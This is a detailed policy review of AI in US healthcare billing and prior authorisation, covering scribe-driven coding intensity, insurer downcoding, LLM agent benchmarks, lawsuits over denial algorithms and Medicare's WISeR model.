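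Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) had better data in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* because they knew when each physician got a scribe. They compared 698 physicians at UCSF who adopted one with 867 who did not, between January 2023 and April 2025. Adopters' billing rose by 1.81 relative value units a week more than their colleagues' (0.86 to 2.75), and their visits by 0.80 a week more (0.05 to 1.56). Adopters also billed 0.04 more units per visit (0.02 to 0.07), after adjustment for visit length, the patient's other illnesses and whether the patient was new.

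UCSF reports that units rose 5.8 per cent and visits 2.8 per cent, so roughly half of the gain came from seeing more patients and half from billing more for each visit. Holmgren and colleagues value the whole gain at $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates. That may be too low, because they may have counted only the units for the physician's own work. The percentages imply about 1.1 units per visit, about half of what a level 3 visit carried even in 2020.

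Insurers denied adopters' claims no more often than other physicians' claims. This is weak evidence that the higher codes were justified, since an insurer that doubts a code can pay for a lower one instead of denying the claim. Physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, although the two groups' billing had followed similar trends beforehand. Holmgren and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the higher codes reflect more accurate coding or upcoding.

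PHTI reports that a hospital group gained an average of $1,004 per provider per month after it introduced a scribe, with 5 per cent more level 5 visits and 7 per cent more level 4 visits among established patients. This is about $12,000 a year, four times the UCSF estimate. PHTI cites a "validation" of returns from Suki's scribe, which KLAS, a health technology research firm, published in January 2026 and Suki hosts on its website. Axios describes it as a case study with gains of "as much as" $1,000. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) repeated the figure in October 2026. Companies have an incentive to showcase their most successful customers, so the $1,004 is not reliable evidence of a typical gain.

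Participants in PHTI's workshop gave more informal evidence. Insurers described an immediate jump in coding intensity when hospitals switched the tools on. Advisory Board (2026) quotes PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, as saying that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity". The providers' agreement counts for more than the insurers', because it does not help them negotiate payment.

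### Hospital stays

The largest estimates of extra spending come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for the association's data company. They counted an admission as complex if its secondary diagnoses put it in a higher-paying DRG. The share of complex admissions rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent in the others.

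The researchers then looked at births, particularly at anaemia caused by heavy bleeding, which can move a maternity stay into a higher-paying group. They split hospitals by whether their use of the anaemia code had grown by more than 30 per cent.

| Share of maternity admissions | Fast-growing hospitals, spring 2022 | Fast-growing hospitals, early 2025 | Other hospitals, spring 2022 | Other hospitals, early 2025 |
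|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded with anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Received a transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusions rose by 0.4 points, less than would be expected if three times as many women had really become anaemic from blood loss. The hospitals in the fast-growing group had started out coding anaemia at about half the rate of the others, so some may have been missing cases. Catching up would account for about half of the increase, but it would not explain why they went on to code anaemia 50% more often than the other hospitals.

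RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a rebuttal written for hospital coders and auditors, argues that the association misunderstands the rules for reporting an additional diagnosis. Under those rules, a hospital can report a condition that staff evaluated or monitored, even if they did not treat it. Doctors usually save transfusions for severe anaemia. They treat milder cases with iron or monitor them with repeat blood tests, which are hard to see in claims. The absence of a transfusion therefore does not show that the diagnosis was wrong.

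Stronger evidence comes from one Blue Cross plan's audit of patients' charts. It examined a hospital system where the share of maternity admissions coded for anaemia rose from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Fewer than 20 per cent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria for anaemia. However, the plan had picked an extreme case, and its own obstetrician helped to judge the charts. The account does not give the number of charts audited or show that the hospital's coders used AI.

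Wennberg and colleagues estimate that the anaemia code added $22 million to spending on births. Across all admissions, inpatient costs per member rose 9 per cent from 2023 to 2024, and they attribute nearly 2 percentage points of that rise to coding intensity. They calculated this from what the plans would have paid if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its earlier level. Their estimate therefore includes any increase in complexity that came from sicker patients.

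BCBSA's press release, *AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, estimates that $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending nationally "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's news service, HFMA (2026), dropped the "may" and reported that AI coding "drove" $2.3 billion in spending. Wennberg and colleagues analysed only inpatient claims, so their report provides no evidence for the outpatient figure, which is the larger part of the total.

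The association's second estimate, published in September 2026, was $942 million in extra inpatient spending over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023. Niasse's *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (2026) reports that secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of it. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for instance, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55 per cent and of excess acid in the body by 33 per cent between early 2023 and late 2025. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, although transfusions did not. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) quotes the association as saying that such diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for software to find.

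This estimate should not be added to the $663 million, because the periods overlap. Blue Cross plans cover more than 100 million people, so $942 million over two years is less than $5 per person per year. That is small compared with a premium, but the estimate covers only hospital admissions.

### Whether AI is the cause

Neither Blue Cross study established which hospitals were using AI to code. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association inferred it from timing, hospitals' press releases about new tools, and billing patterns that resembled those of known users. Inferring AI use from a jump in codes and then blaming the jump on AI is circular. The association also gives one direct comparison, in which a facility's complexity rating rose by 6.7 per cent after it announced a switch to AI, against 0.9 per cent at others in its state. This evidence is anecdotal because it covers a single facility,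 which the association selected. Digital Health Insights also objects that the research does not identify which AI tools hospitals used, if any.

Hospitals were billing for increasingly severe illness years before they had language models. Wennberg and colleagues cite one study that found the trend from 2012 to 2016 and a federal review that found it in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. Trilliant Health cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019. AI may be speeding up a practice that hospitals already had good reason to follow, but a study has to subtract the earlier trend to measure any effect of AI.

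Insurers also have a stake in the answer, because evidence of inflated coding helps them argue for lower payments. The same caution therefore applies to surveys of insurers. Olsen (2026), in *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*, reports on a survey of insurers' views by the consulting firm PwC, in which nearly 70 per cent of the plans surveyed ranked providers' AI tools among the top three causes of rising costs.

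The American Hospital Association, whose members also have a stake, argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and that changes in the coding rules have altered what hospitals report. It cites a 5 per cent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index averages the payment weights of the DRGs that hospitals bill, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. Ageing and the move to outpatient care also can't explain why a few hospitals tripled their anaemia diagnoses among women giving birth while others barely changed theirs.

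The AHA adds that insurers inflate codes themselves. Medicare Advantage plans receive more money for members with more recorded illnesses, and the AHA cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. This is a good reason to distrust insurers' motives but does not show that hospitals code accurately.

Companies that sell billing tools say their products correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The companies could be right about their products and insurers could also be right about the cost. Medicare and insurers set their prices when doctors and hospitals left more out of the record. If software now finds every mild case of anaemia, the higher-paying group fills up with patients who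 cost less to treat than the patients its price was based on. Spending then rises even if every code is accurate, which is why PHTI expects the tools to be inflationary either way.

Better evidence would need the date each hospital or doctor started using a tool, a comparison group and some check of the charts. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health have begun a nationwide study of scribes and spending. Holmgren and colleagues suggest randomly assigning scribes and then comparing bills, which would remove the effect of doctors choosing for themselves whether to use one. Trilliant notes that an auditor could also check a code against a recording of the visit, if the hospital has kept it.

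### How insurers are responding

Insurers are already acting without that evidence. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky report that in October 2025 Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. PHTI describes software that other insurers use to compare the levels doctors bill with those of peers who have similar patients. Some insurers have also cut what they pay for claims with certain modifiers, which are short suffixes that add detail to a procedure code. Advisory Board reports that paying an outlying claim one level lower costs the provider about $50 a visit on average. At that rate, 61 downcoded visits a year, or just over one a week, would cancel the $3,044 that the average UCSF physician gained.

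Automatic downcoding can correct an inflated level but can also penalise a doctor whose patients are complicated. The AHA says that insurers often downcode without reading the medical record, then reverse many of the reductions on appeal. But appealing a $50 reduction may cost more in staff time than it recovers, so a practice may accept a reduction it could have overturned. An insurer that cuts every doubtful claim would then save money even on the claims it was wrong to cut.

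Doctors and state officials have objected to insurers' downcoding policies. PHTI reports that several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn these policies, and that legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI-enabled downcoding. In March, the AHA (2026) asked the federal agency that runs Medicare to curb inappropriate downcoding and automated payment cuts. Limits on downcoding might not protect providers' income, because an insurer can also lower all its rates when a contract is renewed.

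Lower rates hurt providers that never used the tools. Suppose half of an insurer's doctors have scribes and bill 3 per cent more per visit, close to the UCSF figure. Cutting every rate by 1.5 per cent would return the insurer's total spending to its earlier level, but it would leave doctors with scribes about 1.5 per cent ahead and those without them 1.5 per cent behind, although the latter had not changed their billing. PHTI warns that providers without AI tools are disproportionately small, rural and independent. Those practices would then have a strong reason to buy a scribe to recover the lost income, even if it saved them no time.

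### Who bears the cost

Patients pay part of the difference directly. At Medicare's rates, a patient who owes 20 per cent of the bill would pay about $8 more if her back pain visit went from level 3 to level 4. A patient who had not yet met her deductible, the amount she must pay each year before her insurance contributes, would owe the whole $40 difference.

Employers and workers pay most of the rest under private insurance. Many large employers cover their staff's medical bills themselves, so a higher code costs them money immediately. Other employers pay when the insurer raises premiums the next year, and workers share the increase. PwC expects medical costs to rise by 9 per cent in employers' plans and 8.5 per cent in individual plans in 2027, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). Fortune (2026) lists AI as one of five possible causes, so only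 part of that rise would be due to coding.

Taxpayers pay for higher billing through Medicare. In traditional Medicare, higher codes directly increase payments to the doctor or hospital. In Medicare Advantage, an AI scribe that records more diagnoses increases the government's payments to the plan, and the doctor gains only if the contract shares that money. An insurer can therefore lose money from fuller notes in its employer plans and profit from them in Medicare Advantage, at least until the government adjusts its formula. Medicare's administrator, Mehmet Oz, has said that AI will "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term but save money later (Hughes (2026), in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

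Most participants in PHTI's workshop favoured changing prices over disputing individual claims. One proposal is to pay less for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding suddenly becomes more intensive. This would spare practices without scribes, but it would penalise those that had undercoded for years and had only just started to bill correctly. In the longer run, Medicare and insurers could recalculate the value of each visit and DRG to reflect how AI has changed the work and the records. That would be fairer to practices that code accurately, but the new rates would apply to every provider, including those still typing their own notes.

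## How AI prepares and judges prior authorisation requests

Providers and insurers are also automating their dealings over prior authorisation, where a dispute can delay the patient's care as well as the payment. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) summarises their January 2026 *Health Affairs* article, which likens the rush to automate to an arms race. Most of the tools they found on sale serve either insurers or providers, though a few companies offer both sides a shared system. They found little hard evidence of how widely either side uses the tools or how well the tools work.

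### From the order to the request

After the doctor orders an MRI for the woman with back pain, software at the practice must check whether her plan requires approval. Ordinary rules can do this well by looking up the code for the scan (72148) in the insurer's list, if the list is up to date. Finding the plan's criteria is harder because they are in long policy documents. An LLM can pick out the right document and turn it into a checklist.

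Suppose the plan covers the scan if the pain has lasted six weeks and at least four weeks of physiotherapy have failed, or if the patient has numbness or weakness. The software searches the record for evidence on each point. The table shows what it would find in the accurate note of her visit and in the scribe's faulty draft.

| Criterion | Accurate note | Faulty draft |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of pain | Met | Met |
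| Four weeks of physiotherapy without success | Met | Unclear ("weeks of physiotherapy") |
| Numbness or weakness | Not met | Apparently met (numbness in left foot) |
| Outcome | Qualifies because treatment failed | Qualifies because of her husband's symptom |

Either version would get her the scan, but the faulty one would put a false symptom in the insurer's files. If the doctor deleted the numbness but overlooked the missing "four", the request as written would no longer meet the criteria.

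The LLM then drafts a justification. Software fills in the insurer's form, attaches the notes and sends the request. If the insurer asks for more evidence or refuses, the LLM can draft the reply or the appeal. Mello and colleagues say that AI can help providers pick the denials they are most likely to overturn. They warn that predictions based on an insurer's past behaviour could discourage providers from contesting denials by an insurer that rarely backs down, which would reward that insurer for refusing.

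Patients can use the same technology to appeal denials, and Semuels (2026) encourages them to in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes services, some of them free, that write appeals from a patient's records, plan documents and clinical guidelines. HIPAA covers insurers, providers and clearinghouses but not the technology companies, so patients who upload their records may lose some of its protection.

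### Inside the insurer

When the request arrives, the insurer's software checks that it includes the member number, codes and attachments. An LLM can then compare the notes with each criterion and mark the criterion as met, not met or not stated. If every criterion is met, the insurer can approve the scan automatically. Otherwise the request usually goes to a nurse, and then to a physician if the nurse cannot approve it.

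Mello and colleagues think the best requests to automate are those that clearly qualify for approval, because insurers approve most requests. In the state regulators' survey, far more insurers listed AI for approving requests than for denying them. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026), insurers that have long used AI to process claims after treatment are now using it for decisions before treatment.

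PHTI sorts requests by whether the paperwork is in order and whether the treatment fits the plan's clinical criteria. AI can speed up a request that fits the criteria but lacks a document. It helps much less when two physicians may disagree over the same complete record, as with a cancer drug for a use that regulators have not approved. Staff often can't tell these two kinds of request apart when they arrive, because a wrong date or an outdated insurance record can hide whether the treatment fits.

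Some tools learn from an insurer's past decisions instead of following its written criteria. If the insurer refused too many requests, the model will learn to do the same. Mello, quoted in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, said AI could "replicate a bad human system".

### Eighteen sessions or twelve

PHTI gives the example of a provider who requests 18 sessions of physiotherapy when the guideline supports 12. Suppose the sessions are for the woman with back pain. In the usual process, a reviewer at the insurer notices the extra six sessions days after the practice sends the request. The insurer may refuse the request or approve only 12 sessions, which may lead to a dispute.

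Newer products compare the order with the insurer's policy while the patient is still in the room. If a doctor orders 18 sessions to treat a patient's pain, for example, the software shows that 12 could be approved immediately and lists the evidence needed for more. The doctor can order 12 and request another six later if the pain persists. If the patient has a good reason to need all 18, such as a relapse after a shorter course, the doctor can record it and request them all now.

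Ordering 12 sessions is quickest and may be all she needs. If it isn't, the practice has to make a second request, and her treatment may stop while she waits. A doctor who cuts the order just to avoid an argument also gives up six sessions that the insurer never denied, so the patient has nothing to appeal and the insurer's denial rate is lower than it would have been.

Optum, a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, sells such a product, and the insurer Highmark is developing one with Abridge. Optum reports that a version for prescription drugs cut appeals by 88 per cent and denials for missing information by 68 per cent in a pilot with the Cleveland Clinic. PHTI considers the products a long way from working across many insurers and types of care, because each insurer has its own criteria, some of them proprietary.

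### Cheaper rounds, more rounds

PHTI cites estimates that each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. The total of $60 to $80 is several times CAQH's figure of $13.40 for a manual transaction, which counted less of the work.

Insurers initially deny about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, patients and providers appeal 12 per cent of denials, and insurers fully or partly reverse 82 per cent of the denials appealed. About 10 in every 100 denials are reversed (0.12 × 0.82). The 82 per cent probably overstates how many denials are wrong, since people are likely to appeal their strongest cases. But some of the 88 in every 100 that nobody appeals would surely have been reversed too.

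The table covers 1,000 original requests in a scenario where AI halves the cost of a round from $70 to $35. An appeal counts as one extra round. The last row adds the assumptions that insurers respond to cheaper reviews by requiring approval for 50 per cent more services, and that automated questions raise the average to 1.5 rounds per request.

| Scenario | Rounds | Cost per round | Total cost |
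|---|---|---|---|
| Today: 100 denials, 12 appeals | 1,012 | $70 | $70,840 |
| AI halves the cost of a round | 1,012 | $35 | $35,420 |
| Providers also appeal every denial | 1,100 | $35 | $38,500 |
| More services need approval, with more rounds each | 2,250 | $35 | $78,750 |

More appeals alone would not cancel the saving, because denials are only a tenth of requests. If AI halves the cost of a round, the total rises above today's only if the number of rounds more than doubles. If AI cuts the cost by 30 per cent, 43 per cent more rounds would be enough to raise the total above today's. These totals exclude the price of the software.

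Participants in PHTI's workshop said the number of rounds was already growing. Several described "bot wars", in which the two sides' software exchanges messages automatically. One provider complained, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." PHTI found no evidence that AI has lowered the average cost of a decision once the software is paid for, although it may be too early to tell.

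Insurers would also pay for more care if appeals became cheap. If all 100 denials were appealed, even a 50 per cent success rate would mean 50 approvals instead of about 10. Many of those patients presumably need the treatment. But PHTI cites estimates that prior authorisation cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5 per cent, and some of that saving probably comes from denials that nobody contests. An insurer that loses that saving may raise premiums or tighten its criteria.

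### Tests of drafting and matching

LLMs write persuasive requests when they have all the facts. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45 invented cases in five specialties. Each case included the diagnosis, the requested treatment and earlier treatments, but not the insurer's likely reason for denial, which the models had to anticipate. The three models' letters, 135 in all, averaged 11.69, 11.98 and 11.82 out of 12, and the researchers detected no clinical hallucinations.

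A further check found that the letters often lacked billing codes, the period for which approval was needed and an adequate follow-up plan. These gaps are easy to fix, because ordinary software can fill most of them from the EHR. The near-perfect scores are less impressive because each model received a tidy summary of the patient's history, whereas in a real clinic the software would have to find the failed treatments in years of notes. The scoring may also have been lenient, since a manual audit corrected 62 scores, all upwards.

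Judging a request against the rules is harder, especially if information is missing. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, tested six models on South Korea's national rules for drugs to treat three gynaecological cancers. The Korean insurer applies these rules to claims after treatment, but the task is much like the review an American insurer does before treatment. For each of 74 treatments, the researchers wrote one case that met the rules, one that broke them and one that lacked a fact needed to decide. Specialists and a nurse who reviews claims checked the answers.

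| Type of case | Range across the six models, share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Meets the rules | 93.2–98.6% |
| Breaks the rules | 86.5–97.3% |
| Lacks a necessary fact | 44.6–70.3% |
| All 222 cases | 77.9–88.7% |

For example, the rules cover the drug topotecan for recurrent cervical cancer as a second treatment but not as a first. If the case does not state which treatment this would be, the right answer is that there is not enough information to decide. The models often decided such cases anyway, nearly always in the patient's favour. Of the 235 wrong answers across all six models, 196 came from filling in missing information in this way. Telling the models to check the conditions one by one made no significant difference, and converting the rule book from PDF to plain text made the results worse.

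A provider's tool that fills in missing facts will send out incomplete requests and risk denial. An insurer's tool that does the same will approve some requests it should have queried. This is usually better for the patient than a wrongful denial, but the insurer can end up paying for treatment that doesn't suit her. A third of the test cases lacked a necessary fact, and the share may be higher or lower in real requests. The models also received structured facts instead of clinical notes, so they did not have to find the evidence themselves.

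### Doing the whole job

To complete a request, software must also look up the patient, read the policy, fill in forms, attach the right file and record the result. For *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) built imitations of an EHR, two insurer portals and a fax system. They gave 135 tasks to AI agents, which operate software by clicking and typing. Sixty tasks were about prior authorisation and another 60 about denials and appeals.

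The most successful agent, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 36.3 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 got more of the individual steps right (82.8 per cent) but completed only 26.7 per cent of the tasks, because a single wrong step failed the whole task. Tasks averaged about 12.6 steps, so GPT-5.4 would have completed only about 9 per cent if its errors were spread randomly across steps. Its errors must have clustered in certain tasks, so a hospital might automate the easy ones if it could identify them in advance.

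How developers set up an agent matters as much as the model. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench*, a page that tracks results on the test, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 14.8 to 51.9 per cent in one set-up when it received a structured description of the screen instead of a picture. Some agents scored above 90 per cent when given instructions written for each task. Anthropic later reported 51.9 per cent for two newer models, but it used its own version of the test with guides to each portal, so the result isn't directly comparable. A hospital that writes careful instructions for the portals it uses every day should get better results than the headline scores.

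*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both sides of the process in a more elaborate simulation, with a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best agents completed 29.3 per cent of the provider's requests and 41.3 per cent of the insurer's reviews. Claude Opus 4.6, the best reviewer, succeeded in all three attempts on 40 per cent of the review tasks, so it handled nearly the same cases correctly each time. Across the whole benchmark, errors of clinical or procedural judgement caused 35.4 per cent of failures, agents failing to take a required final step caused 23.3 per cent, and hallucinations caused under 1 per cent.

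Chen and colleagues then had an agent for the provider and an agent for the insurer, both running GPT-5.5, handle 23 requests together. They completed none correctly. In 18 cases the insurer's agent never finished the physician's decision. In five cases the agents should have arranged a call between the two physicians, but neither requested one.

χ-Bench has only 25 tasks for each side and no strong human baseline, and staff who follow the same handbook would also make mistakes. The models it tested date from the first half of 2026. Still, the results suggest that connecting two automated systems creates failures that neither side would find by testing its own system.

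### The older algorithms in the lawsuits

The best-known lawsuits over automated denials concern older software, not language models. Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, is about nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient leaving hospital with records of past patients to estimate how long she will need care, for example in a nursing home. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to stop paying for care that Medicare Advantage members' doctors said they still needed. The class could include thousands of people in 21 states, according to Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*.

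The complaint attributes a 90 per cent error rate to nH Predict, based on how often denials were reversed on appeal. Like the 82 per cent for Medicare Advantage as a whole, this is not the error rate for all denials, because so few patients appeal. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions but is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company's decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. A judge dismissed several claims in 2025 but let the breach of contract claims continue. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the company has had to hand over internal information.

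The suit against Cigna, also from 2023, is about a simpler program called PxDx. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for the procedure. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors rejected mismatched claims in batches without opening patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says that PxDx is not AI, only sorts codes for common, low-cost services, and cannot block care because it runs after treatment. The last point has some force, but a patient whose claim is denied after treatment still gets the bill.

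An LLM could have avoided some of the alleged faults, since it can read the notes that nH Predict reduces to a few characteristics and PxDx does not use. It could also write a convincing reason for each denial, which would make a careless review look careful. Bias is a risk with both kinds of software. KFF cites a study in which algorithms that used past spending as a measure of need greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, who have had less access to care. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* cites a study in which LLMs recommended invasive procedures more often for patients described as Black, LGBTQIA+ or homeless.

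The lawsuits depend on whether anyone assessed the individual patient, so their outcome will also matter for insurers that use LLMs. The US Labor Department brought a similar case against a large company that administers employers' health plans, alleging that it denied claims in bulk without considering each patient. The company settled, and a fund will compensate members. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) reports that blanket denials made with AI have also led to congressional investigations and prompted important providers to leave insurers' networks.

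### Deadlines, data and who may deny

Since 1 January 2026, a federal rule issued in 2024 (CMS-0057-F) has required insurers in most public programmes to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days, according to the health magazine POZ. From 1 January 2027, plans in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the children's insurance programme and the federal insurance marketplace must also offer a standard data interface. A provider's software can use it to check whether a service needs approval, fetch the documentation template and receive the decision. As issued, the rule left out prescription drugs, and it does not cover most employer plans.

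The interface could replace much of the portal work that was difficult for the agents in HealthAdminBench. It standardises how providers and insurers exchange information, but each insurer can still set its own criteria. A request for 18 sessions of physiotherapy would therefore reach the insurer faster but be just as open to dispute.

In June 2025 more than 50 insurers voluntarily pledged to stop requiring approval for some services by 2026, including common procedures such as colonoscopies, and to have medical professionals review denials made on clinical grounds. By 2027 they aim to answer at least 80 per cent of electronic requests in real time if the documentation is complete. Only 40 per cent of requests were fully electronic in 2024. At that share, an insurer could meet the target while answering fewer than a third of all its requests in real time.

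The rules on denials depend on the type of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer cannot decide medical necessity with an algorithm that does not account for the patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. Medicaid's managed care rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make the decision but do not mention AI. The main development in traditional Medicare is a test of AI-assisted prior authorisation.

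KFF describes a growing number of state laws on insurers' use of AI. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care as medically unnecessary. Alabama requires AI decisions to reflect the patient's clinical history, Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect the software at any time. These laws do little for most workers with insurance through an employer, because their employers pay the claims themselves and a federal law, ERISA, generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the government has not explained what that means when AI is involved.

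Most of the state laws cover only judgements of medical necessity, so an insurer may be able to reject a request on administrative grounds without involving a clinician. If the woman's note says "weeks of physiotherapy", the insurer could return her MRI request as incomplete without deciding whether she needs the scan. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome but keep general consumer protection laws. KFF says it is unclear whether the states' rules on insurers would survive.

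### What the clinician sees before signing

A rule that a clinician must make or review every denial makes a named person answerable for it, but whether that person also prevents mistakes depends on what they read. Suppose the insurer's LLM summarises the MRI request, reports that the length of the physiotherapy is not documented and recommends denial, although the physiotherapist's letter, on page 30 of the attachments, gives the length as four weeks. A clinician could satisfy a rule that requires their signature after reading only the summary. They would have no reason to look for the letter, and automation bias would make them more likely to agree with the LLM. A reviewer who read the whole file might find the letter.

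Mello and colleagues worry that reviewers form their view from an AI summary, and that insurers press reviewers to follow the software's recommendation. They propose that insurers attest to using AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the rest without an AI summary or recommendation to deny, even if that saved less time.

This would protect the reviewer's independence but could also lose some of the LLM's help. Human reviewers overlook things in long files too, and an LLM might have found the letter on page 30 that a tired physician missed. An insurer could keep some of this help by having the LLM point to the passages relevant to each criterion without recommending a decision. It could also ask reviewers to decide first, then show them the LLM's recommendation and send disagreements to a second physician. Regulators could test these arrangements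 by planting errors in the summaries.

Providers have a similar weakness. Mello and colleagues found that some of the staff who prepare insurance requests at Stanford's hospitals knew very little about how generative AI works or where it goes wrong. If a doctor signs an AI-drafted justification without checking it, any error in it reaches the insurer's reviewer. The insurer's LLM may then confirm that the request matches the attached note, because both contain the same error.

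Regulators could also examine how often an insurer's reviewers disagree with the software's recommendation and how long they spend on each file. Neither figure would prove that a denial was wrong, but a reviewer who almost never disagrees and spends only a few seconds on each file is adding little. Providers cannot make this check themselves. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, so a doctor writing an appeal may not know whether a physician weighed the evidence or software failed to find it.

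## Medicare's test of AI-assisted prior authorisation

In 2023 prior authorisation applied to less than 1 per cent of traditional Medicare's spending under Part B, which pays for doctors and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which is due to end on 31 December 2031.

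CMS assigned a private company, usually a technology firm, to review prior authorisation requests in each state and encourages these vendors to use AI. A vendor earns a share of the savings when it refuses a request. Medicare's regional contractors, which process ordinary claims, are paid only what their reviews cost, as Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

### The services and what Medicare spends on them

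The model covers 13 services in its first year, according to Cohen (2026) in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Counts of 15 include two services that CMS postponed, deep brain stimulation and a minimally invasive operation for a narrowed spine. Counts of 17 date from the model's 2025 announcement and probably include skin substitutes more than once, because several local coverage rules apply to them. Siliezar (2026), in *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, gives 41 types of service, probably by dividing the same list more finely.

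The 13 treatments include epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, some neck and knee operations, and devices for incontinence. Skin substitutes, products for covering chronic wounds, are included only in states with an active local coverage rule for them. The model excludes emergency care and does not change Medicare's criteria for covering a treatment.

KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) estimates that traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion nationwide on these services in 2024, or 5.3 per cent of Part B spending. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of this, mainly because their average price per service rose from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. Prior authorisation has no direct effect on prices. In January 2026 CMS also introduced a fixed national rate for skin substitutes, which it expects to cut spending on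 them by nearly 90 per cent.

That leaves about $2 billion a year for the other services. About a fifth of the people who used any of the services in 2024 (207,500) were in the six states, so the model may apply to roughly $400 million of that spending. KFF expects a modest effect in the first year.

### Two routes to a decision

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives practices two options. An Ohio practice that wants to implant a permanent nerve stimulator in an older patient with chronic pain, for example, can request approval first, or it can treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

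| | Request first | Review before payment |
|---|---|---|
| When the vendor sees the records | Before treatment | After treatment, when the practice sends its claim |
| Time allowed | 3 days for the vendor, or 2 if delay could endanger the patient | 45 days for the provider to send records, then 3 days for the vendor |
| If the vendor agrees | Approval lasts 120 days | Medicare pays the claim |
| If the vendor refuses | Resubmit, or treat anyway and appeal the denied claim | Appeal the denied claim |

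On the first route, the practice sends the request to the vendor or to Medicare's regional contractor, which forwards it. The vendor's software can check the notes against Medicare's criteria, and CMS wants vendors to approve requests automatically where possible. A licensed clinician must review a request before the vendor refuses it on medical grounds. The vendor must explain the refusal in a letter to the practice, with a copy for the patient.

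The practice can then add evidence and resubmit as often as it likes. With each resubmission, it can ask to discuss the case with a clinician who knows the specialty. It cannot appeal the refusal, because Medicare's appeals process starts from a denied claim. The doctor must first implant the stimulator, after warning the patient that Medicare may not pay. The regional contractor then denies the claim, and the practice or the patient can appeal. If the patient decides against the operation, there is no claim to appeal.

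The second route avoids the wait but puts the whole payment at risk. If the practice does not send the records in time, the contractor denies the claim. If the main service is refused, Medicare also won't pay for related services on its list.

CMS also planned to start granting exemptions in July 2026. A provider qualifies by making at least ten requests in an assessment period and having at least 90 per cent approved. The exemption lasts at least a year. Vendors can lower the 90 per cent threshold but not raise it.

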